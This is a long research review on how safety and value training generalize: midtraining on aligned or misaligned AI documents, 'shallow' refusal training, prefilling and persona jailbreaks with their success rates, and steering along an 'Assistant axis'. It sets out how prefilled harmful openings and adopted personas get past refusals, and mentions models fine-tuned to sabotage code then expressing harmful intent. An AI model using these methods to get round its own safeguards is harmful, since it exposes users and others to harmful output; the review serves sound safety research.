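In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model and got much weaker results. It trained a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of documents about either aligned or misaligned AI. Both versions, and a third without the extra documents, then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

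On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions scored in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tests where the model worked as an agent, all three had about the same average score. These results seriously challenge the idea that such documents give a model firm values. However, OpenAI tested only one kind of document and added it only after ordinary pretraining.

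### Better timing or more training?

If values taught early last longer, the reason could be the timing or simply the extra training. In the persona experiment, the early and late versions learned from the same comments, so the early version's lead did not come from seeing more of them. However, the late version saw the comments while its learning rate was falling, which may have limited how much it learned from each one. The lead on the dilemmas was also smaller in models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, at about 4 points instead of 19. Minder and colleagues interpret this as a sign that early training matters more as models grow. That may be right, but the evidence is limited to two model sizes with one training run each.

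Tice and colleagues found little benefit from starting early. When they added aligned-AI documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time after post-training. When they spread about ten times as many throughout training, the rate was 13.2%. Their test questions resembled the training documents more closely than the dilemmas resembled the comments, which may be why adding the documents late worked almost as well.

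Neither study shows that early training works better than the same amount of extra post-training. In the persona experiment, the comments totaled about 2.7 billion tokens and the answers in the default SFT mix totaled 76 million, so the early version was trained on about 36 times as much text expressing the constitution's values before post-training as during it. A model without the early training might do as well if its SFT stage were much larger.

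Comparisons are harder still because researchers use the word "midtraining" for different things. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varied only the end of pretraining. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: general web pages, web pages chosen with a different filter, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety material, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety material contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then went through the same SFT and DPO.

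After SFT, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. DPO on ordinary preference data then made them refuse fewer harmful requests, but by different amounts. Lu and colleagues measured the loss and compared it with that of the web-text copy:

loss = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO

protection = loss in the web-text copy − loss in the other copy

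Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy, a difference of 8.2 points. The other four kinds of text, including the writing about norms, gave little or no protection. The result held over three repeats with different random seeds. Reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to safety, also reduced refusal far less in the safety-text copy than in the web-text copy.

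Order also mattered, since safety text protected refusals when it came last but not when the same amount of web text followed it. This may not conflict with the advantage of early comments, because Lu and colleagues measured refusals, and late comments also worked well against jailbreaks in the persona experiment. The protection nearly disappeared when the final 500 million tokens were a tiny fraction of the training before them, as they would be for a model already trained on trillions of tokens. A developer of a large model would probably need much more safety text to get the same effect.

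The tests after SFT did not show how much of a model's refusal behaviour the next stage of training would remove. This makes released models harder to compare, because two models that refuse equally often can lose different amounts of that behaviour with further training.

### Teaching compassion for animals

Some researchers have tried to teach a model one value and test how far it generalizes. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animal welfare as a normal part of good decision-making. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On 26 test questions about animal welfare, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

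The comparison is quite uneven because the first copy trained on 5.12 million tokens of documents and the second on only 0.19 million tokens of answers. The researchers also helped develop the test, and a language model graded it without a check against human experts. The result shows that these documents worked better than these answers, but not that documents teach values better in general.

The value did seem to spread beyond animals. Models trained on the documents also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the documents never mentioned people. Liu and colleagues' study of values from Claude's constitution offers some help in predicting such effects. They found that Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 models of different sizes represent the 66 values internally in similar patterns, with an average correlation of 0.84. They used one model's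 representations to sort 266 values into four groups, roughly concerned with relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and integrity. These groups reflected the side effects of training on a value better than two existing groupings based on written descriptions or theories of human values.

Compassion for animals didn't last well through unrelated training. After 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the document-trained copy's score fell from 76.8% to 47.9%, while the other copy was at 41.7%. After 5,000 examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, no longer a significant difference. The last part of the gap closed because the other copy's score rose by ten points, so the test may partly measure skill at answering questions.

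The effects Tice and colleagues found survived far more post-training than these did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, because they added their documents after the model's original instruction training, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model. If so, the animal study is better evidence about adding values to a finished assistant than about teaching them before post-training.

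### When later examples disagree

Values taught before post-training are most useful if they can fill the gaps that post-training leaves. Developers can't show a model every situation it will meet, and the examples they do show may be consistent with several motives. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, found that training a model on documents about its intended behaviour can shape how the model generalises from later fine-tuning.

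*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this holds up in models with up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers invented a shipping world in which the model assigns crews to trade runs. It can follow a charter, which chooses crews by their qualifications and how little work they have had, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both groups then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice.

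In new cases where the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had trained on the profit documents. The examples had left open which motive to follow, and the earlier documents determined which one the model chose. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that went against the earlier documents, the rates fell to 13% for the charter and 46% for profit. The charter model had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter during midtraining.

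The 2% figure makes the models' motives seem slightly easier to change than they were, because the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives. All the examples that distinguished between the two went against the motive in the earlier documents. Still, real post-training data probably contains many accidental examples like these, and developers may not notice them. When the researchers used equal numbers of conflicting examples on each side, both motives still weakened.

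The documents also made up only partly for missing fine-tuning examples. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, training on charter documents raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. In a 27-billion-parameter model, compliance rose from 26% to 37%. Most of these experiments used one training run per condition, a fictional task and a fairly short post-training stage, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial models.

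The largest model's answers to questions about the charter showed little sign of the change. After the 164 conflicting examples, it answered correctly, and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, about as often as before. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, a smaller model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

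## Safety training that reaches only the first words of an answer

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so training that changes only the first few tokens can change the whole answer. If a model opens with "I cannot", the rest of a refusal usually follows, as it would in any text that began that way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training was working largely like this, a problem they called shallow safety alignment. If they are right, training on many more refusals could still change little in the model beyond how it begins its answers.

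### Measuring depth token by token

To see how far into an answer the effect reaches, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between an aligned model (one that has had safety training) and its base model separately at each position k:

KL at position k = Σ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) · ln[π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<k₎)]

Here x is a harmful request, y₍<k₎ is the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer to it, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. Both models receive the same partial answer. A high value at a large k means that safety training still affects what the model would write next, even after many tokens of a harmful answer.

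In the invented example below, a model can only continue the harmful answer or switch to a refusal. The base model continues 90% of the time at every position.

| Position | Shallow model continues | KL from base | Deep model continues | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.22 | 1% | 2.22 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.04 | 5% | 1.99 |
| 50 | 90% | 0.00 | 10% | 1.76 |

At position 5, for instance, the shallow model's divergence is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. Both models refuse 99% of direct requests, so asking harmful questions directly won't show the difference between them.

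A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote harmful answers to 330 requests. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of these answers than later on.

The researchers also gave base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and let them write the rest. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Model | Base, no opening supplied | Base, "I apologize" | Base, "I apologize, but I cannot" | Aligned, no opening supplied |
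|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

With the longer opening, the base models were about as safe as the aligned ones. This shows that pretraining had already taught them how to continue a refusal, so safety training only needed to teach them to start one. Safety training may have taught them other things too, but the KL measurements suggest that most of its effect was at the start of an answer.

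Safety training that reaches only the first words of an answer fails when something gets the model past those words. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama 2 model went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%. Other attacks search for prompts that make a compliant opening likely, or sample many answers until one starts by complying. Later fine-tuning can also undo refusals quickly, and it changes the first few tokens most.

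Newer models have the same problem. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that starting a reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers counted refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed cases where a model abandoned the harmful answer without using one.

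### Why training settles for the opening

The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the product to zero by making the first token impossible, even if the model would certainly write the rest once it had started.

Ordinary training data does little to prevent this. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers don't normally begin explaining how to do something harmful and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. Once those answers nearly always open with a refusal, the model rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

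Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that a model may have little left to learn from the later words of a refusal. In SFT, the training signal on a token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If "I" has a probability of 0.1 at the start of an answer, the signal is 0.9. If a later word has a probability of 0.99 because the refusal is already under way, the signal is 0.01. They prove more generally, for SFT and DPO, that if the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, a small change in its weights changes its next-token probabilities at those positions by at most an amount proportional to √(2ε).

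The proof describes the start of training and assumes that later tokens have probabilities close to 1. In the Llama models tested, probabilities rose steeply after the first few tokens but settled nearer 0.5 than 1. A token with a probability of 0.5 still gives a substantial training signal, so predictability probably explains only part of why the effect of safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens. The lack of training examples that recover from a bad start probably explains more.

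### Teaching a model to recover

Recovery training supplies those missing examples. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse immediately. The other half of the time, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to keep its behavior from changing on other requests.

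| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence at later positions rose too. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The original model already refused direct requests, so these 256 examples helped mainly by covering a situation that its earlier training had missed. They worked best against the attack that most resembled them, and attacks using optimised prompts still succeeded fairly often.

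Their second remedy protects the first few tokens during later fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token r times as likely as it was in the original aligned model. The method multiplies the usual training signal for that token by

weight = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where a higher β gives stronger protection. The researchers set β at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token becomes ten times as likely, its weight falls to 0.02 at positions two to five but only to 0.89 later in the answer. Training can therefore still teach the content of a new task while the opening stays close to the original.

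After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time without the constraint and 4.6% with it. Fine-tuning for dialogue summaries raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4% without the constraint and to 3.2% with it, and the constrained model's summaries were almost as good. On grade-school mathematics, the model scored 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. The constraint makes the safety training harder to remove but doesn't extend it beyond the first words of an answer, and it only works if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it.

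More recent methods try to extend the effect of safety training to the whole answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer became after training, as a difference in log-probability. Training in stages raised the average difference at positions 20 to 100 from the baseline's 3.3 to 9.0. If the logarithms are natural, the typical unsafe token became about 8,000 times less likely, compared with about 27 times under the baseline. The baseline result suggests that ordinary safety training sometimes reaches past the opening. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for reasoning models, reports high KL divergence throughout the answer on safety data and low divergence on general data.

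### Harm that the model still represents

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models with recovery training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, and a short round of harmless fine-tuning removed most of the protection.

The same researchers found that models still represent harmfulness far into an answer. They interrupted the answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's internal activations at that point. A simple classifier using these activations distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. Classification was much less accurate with activations from the last word the model had written.

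Two defences build on this, and neither changes the model's weights. The first inserts the marker every so often, lets the model write up to 20 tokens, and stops the answer if those tokens contain a refusal. The second uses the classifier to decide when to stop the answer. The table gives refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens, across four sets of requests.

| Version | Refusal rate |
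|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% |
| Marker and a short continuation | 79–94% |
| Marker and classifier | 99.7–100% |

The classifier result held for harmful answers of up to 2,500 tokens. But a classifier learns from its own labelled examples, so its accuracy shows only that the model contains the information, not that the model uses it. The first defence requires no new training, so it is better evidence about the model itself. It also supports the original diagnosis, because the marker puts the model back at the start of a turn, where it learned to refuse. The model still tended to refuse after hundreds of harmful tokens, but only when a new turn began.

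These defences help a company that runs the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads the weights can simply switch them off.

### Putting a decision at the start

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, take an approach almost opposite to recovery training. They reason that if the opening largely determines the answer, it is a good place for an explicit safety decision. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then writes "comply" or "refuse", and then replies.

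They trained this format with reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless multi-turn conversations. In the simpler version, the model gets a reward if its decision matches the known type of conversation and a reply follows, so no other model has to judge the reply. The table shows the average share of safe answers across five multi-turn tests.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
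| Original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| SFT on safe conversations | 75.9% | 59.9% |
| Assess-and-decide instructions only | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Instructions and reinforcement learning | 90.4% | 93.4% |

The KL divergence between this model and its version before reinforcement learning was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. A plot of the reply alone might therefore make the training look shallow, even though it had changed how the model decided what to do.

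The decision mattered most. When the researchers removed it but kept the assessment, the model was less safe than the untrained model against attacks written by people. Removing the assessment reduced safety less but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Assessing the user's intent apparently isn't enough unless the model then decides what to do.

The training also raised wrongful refusals on one test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen. Attacks written by people still succeeded against the trained Llama model about 40% of the time. The tests replayed fixed conversations, so an attacker who adapted to the new format might do better.

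### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training changes a model's surface behaviour more than what underlies it predates the research on refusals. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023; a different Zhou from the persona study) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

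*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of comparisons. In a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve answer quality, but more varied prompts did. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* showed that a well-designed prompt could close much of the gap between base and tuned models without any training.

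Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 training examples included 13 refusals or partial refusals. The model answered 24 of the 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Although it was a good assistant for ordinary requests, Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that it was less robust than commercial models and that an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer.

Later tests found that the hypothesis holds better for style than for skill. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples per task. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving. A Llama 3 model trained on the LIMA set got 14.7% of grade-school math problems right, compared with 46.5% for one trained on 1,000 math examples. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred the LIMA model's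 answers 84% of the time, so an evaluation based only on its preferences would have missed the need for more training.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) found that safety was largely superficial in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They trained only the output layer of a base Llama 2 model, which turns the model's final internal state into token probabilities, to imitate the chat version. In the 7-billion-parameter model, harmful answers fell from 66% to zero, the same as in the chat version. Mathematics scores rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, well short of the chat version's 23.0%. The trained layer reproduced the chat version's first few tokens almost perfectly but was less accurate later in the answer.

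Chen and colleagues measured safety with harmful questions, so their result of zero shows how easily a model can learn to refuse but doesn't show how well the refusals would survive an attack. When the same base model was fine-tuned on the LIMA examples, it learned the manner of an assistant without learning to refuse. It gave harmful answers 84% of the time, more often than before fine-tuning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what "superficial" means by measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score:

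C(task, score | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches the score with access to the model

A program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of weight changes. With a program of about 545 bytes, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model reached 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter base model needed roughly 600 kilobytes to reach its best score, but after post-training, making the program longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. The post-training data included examples for this test, which could explain part of the change.

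Both sides can be partly right under this definition, because a small amount of information can bring out strong performance while a still higher score may need far more. The figures are only upper bounds, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the same measure for unsafe abilities. That would be a useful test of robustness, because a refusal that a few hundred bytes can undo is fragile, however many examples were used to train it.

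### From refusals to values

Once a model has had enough training to refuse direct requests, its refusals seem to depend more on where in the output training acts than on how much training there is. Recovery training achieved a lot with 256 examples, and in the persona experiment, raising the safety share of the data beyond 5% brought only modest gains. But these comparisons don't isolate placement, because recovery training also adds examples and the assess-and-decide model also writes more before it replies. Removing the decision line is the closest test of placement alone, because the data and the reward stayed the same.

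It is less clear whether this applies to values. A refusal has a standard opening that largely determines the rest of the answer, whereas an answer about immigration can begin neutrally and take a position three paragraphs later. The per-token studies of safety training looked at harmful and general requests, so they can't show whether the effect of training on values fades over the course of an answer in the same way.

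Refusals and moral judgement also appear to be partly separate inside a model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked both through the training of Olmo 3 7B. The model's internal representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and SFT shifted it once without rebuilding it. The direction that controls refusals was largely new after post-training. Deleting that direction cut the refusal rate on a test set from 25% to zero but hardly affected moral judgements. In another experiment, refusals depended mainly on whether a request seemed harmful, and about three-quarters of what influenced them lay outside the representation of moral content.

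That last experiment tested only Olmo, and a similar check on Llama 3.1 8B suggested that Llama's refusals depend on moral content more broadly. But the Olmo result fits the persona experiment, where removing the refusal direction left the models' lead on value questions intact. A model may therefore have fairly stable values even if it is easy to jailbreak, and reliable refusals may not mean that its values are stable.

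A model can also represent a value without acting on it, much as the models in the refusal tests represented harm but went ahead anyway. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave models tasks that conflicted with certain values and told them to leave those values out. DeepSeek-R1 had been among the models most likely to put the values first, but with this instruction it resisted in none of 100 cases. Its written reasoning mentioned the concern in 83 of them, but treated it as something the task required the model to set aside.

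The closest equivalent to a recovery test for values is the experiment with values from Claude's constitution, which varied which values the models learned together. After an inserted lapse, some models returned to their values more readily than others. None of these studies tested whether examples of returning to a value after a lapse would help as much as recovery examples helped with refusals.

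## The assistant persona inside the model and what pulls it away

A model's answers may also depend on which character it plays. A base model can continue an advice column, a villain's monologue or a quarrel on a web forum because it learned from many kinds of text. If post-training mostly makes one character the default, a conversation that brings out a different character could change the values the model expresses without changing its weights.

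### Many characters, one default

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) names this idea and surveys the evidence for it. In its account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

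The account predicts that each training example will strengthen the kinds of character who would have given that answer. For instance, models trained to slip security flaws into code later expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the examples were evidence about the Assistant's character. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared.

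A stricter version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. For two possible characters A and B,

odds of A over B after an example = odds before × P(answer | A) / P(answer | B)

Suppose character A keeps its position when a user pushes back and character B gives in. Both would write the same answer to a routine coding question, so even a million such examples wouldn't change the odds of A over B. If A is twice as likely as B to give an answer that holds firm, ten such answers multiply those odds by 1,024. On this view, extra post-training makes a model firmer only if the examples distinguish a firm character from a weak one.

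Marks and colleagues think the strict version goes too far. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message, rather than reply to it, in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's.

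Marks and colleagues build on ideas others had already discussed and mostly use them to explain known results. In *the persona selection model*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter objects that supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. If training on insecure code had been harmless, they could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. The reply was that the training examples look more like sabotage than carelessness. Because the two sides disagree about how the examples look, new predictions would be more convincing than further argument about old results. *Story Imprinting* (2026) presents a harder case, in which fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters shifted the Assistant's traits, although the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant.

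The theory doesn't predict that more post-training always helps. Marks and colleagues expect that training on a much larger scale could give a model goals that belong to no persona, though they saw no sign that the theory became less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A commenter in the same discussion expects heavy reinforcement learning on agent tasks to distort the Assistant instead of replacing it. In either case, the extra training would make the model less like the character its developer chose.

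### Finding the Assistant in the activations

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026; a different Lu) looked for the Assistant in the internal activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. A model's activations for one token at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers wanted a direction in that space that separates the Assistant from other characters. They found one in five steps:

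1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote descriptions of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. (A system prompt is an instruction that comes before the conversation.) They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
2. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all.
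3. For each role with at least ten fully in-character answers, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers. They call the result a role vector.
4. They put the same questions to the model with no role, or with an instruction such as to respond as itself, and averaged those activations too.
5. They subtracted the average role vector from the default average. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

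Suppose activations had two dimensions instead of thousands, with a default average of (8, 3) and an average role vector of (2, 3). The axis is the difference between them, (6, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. An answer's position on the axis is the dot product of its activations with this scaled vector. An answer at (5, 9) has position 5, halfway between the role-playing average of 2 and the default of 8. Its second coordinate doesn't affect its position.

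Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so the calculation alone doesn't show that the axis is important. Lu and colleagues therefore also ran principal component analysis on the role vectors alone, to find the directions along which they vary most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as evaluators and consultants. The default Assistant lay within 3% of the full range from one end of this direction, but well inside the range on the next nine. At the middle layer, the main direction and the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones.

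The axis is also easy to reproduce, at least in Qwen. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt it in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, using only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the similarity between two of their own runs.

But the axis describes only a small part of what happens inside a model. In ordinary chat conversations, all the role directions together accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.

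### Pushing a model along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's activations at every token, a technique called steering. They told the models to play one of 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually answered that they were an AI that could help with legal or coding questions. When steered away from the Assistant, they more often answered as the character. Qwen, playing an economist, gave its birthplace as São Paulo. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, while Llama split evenly between the two. With stronger steering, the models often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

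The researchers then used the axes from assistant models to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had never learned to be an assistant. They had the models complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led to completions with more speakers who were therapists or consultants, more who described themselves as friendly or kind, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. Apparently, the base models already represented helpful professionals along this direction, and post-training added associations such as being an AI.

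In a further test, the base version of Gemma read the answers that the assistant version had written. Its role vectors were nearly identical to the assistant version's, with cosine similarities above 0.99. This shows that the base model can represent the same characters. It doesn't show that the base model would play them the same way, because it only read the answers.

A model that plays a role may also keep much of the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of Gemma 3 4B into features and compared the model answering as itself, playing a role such as a teacher or a dog, and writing a story. The role-playing personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added others, while characters in the model's stories lacked that core. So a low position on the axis doesn't necessarily mean that the Assistant has disappeared.

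### Attacks that supply another character

Some jailbreaks work by telling a model to adopt a persona that would agree to a harmful request. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of such a persona with a harmful question, across 44 categories of harm. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the questions without the persona. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

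These models had all gone through full post-training. Their safety training worked almost perfectly on direct questions but failed most of the time once the prompt gave them a different character to play. Recovery examples and safety decisions at the start of an answer helped against other attacks, but they address a different weakness. A persona attack doesn't need to insert harmful text into the model's answer, because it changes which character is answering.

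Steering the models towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For instance, when Llama was asked to play an eco-extremist and explain how to disrupt a polluting business, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism. Steering away from the Assistant made the attacks only slightly more successful, perhaps because the persona in the prompt already had most of that effect.

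### Fifteen turns of conversation

A model can also move away from the Assistant when nobody is attacking it. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics each and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated this with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, so that the result wouldn't depend on the habits of one simulated user.

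The models stayed close to the Assistant end of the axis in the coding and writing conversations but ended up much further away in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users.

To see what kinds of message went with these movements, the researchers turned about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models near the Assistant. Four kinds of message moved them away:

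- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- asking what its experiences feel like
- asking for writing in a particular author's voice
- confiding emotional distress

The embedding of the latest user message predicted the position of the model's next answer well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but it hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer (R² of 0.10).

### Is it really drift?

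Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. The word "drift" suggests instead a gradual slide, in which each turn starts where the last one ended. If Lu and colleagues are right, the average line slopes downward because the users' messages become more emotional or philosophical, and a request for help with a spreadsheet should bring the model back.

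The R² of 0.10 is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Suppose a model's position depended entirely on the latest message, and consecutive positions had a correlation of ρ because people tend to stay on a subject. Under simple assumptions, the latest message would then explain a share of about

(1 − ρ)/2

of the variation in the change from one turn to the next. With ρ = 0.8, that is 0.10. Each change also depends on the previous message, which the analysis left out. A low figure is therefore what a model with no momentum at all could produce, but a model with some momentum could produce it too. A better test would give a model the same message after different conversations and compare its answers.

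One of the case studies comes close to this test. The user told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and its position immediately moved far from the Assistant. Questions about the character's background moved it further away, while requests for ordinary explanations moved it back. Qwen had consistently helped with unethical requests earlier in the conversation, but after enough requests for explanations it returned to its normal range and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Recent messages clearly mattered, but the fact that Qwen refused only half the time suggests that the earlier role still had some effect.

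Models may also differ in how they move away from the assistant persona. Danilov and colleagues found a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which features linked to role-play and storytelling become active. Strong emotion from a user sometimes triggered it during ordinary assistant conversations and led to bizarre, theatrical replies. Gemma 3 4B entered this state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns, so "drift" describes Llama's change better than Gemma's.

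Earlier researchers used the word for a different problem. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B moved away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. Li and colleagues attributed this to the model's declining attention to its system prompt. The models in the 15-turn conversations had no system prompt, so declining attention to one can't explain why they moved.

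The distinction affects what users should watch for. If the latest message matters most, a short conversation about grief could move a model further from its assistant persona than a long one about databases. But fifteen turns is short by current standards, and *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in much longer coding sessions.

### Does distance from the Assistant lead to harm?

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position predicts harmful answers. The model first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the model was from the Assistant in its first answer, the more harmful its second answer tended to be, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring these shows that position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness.

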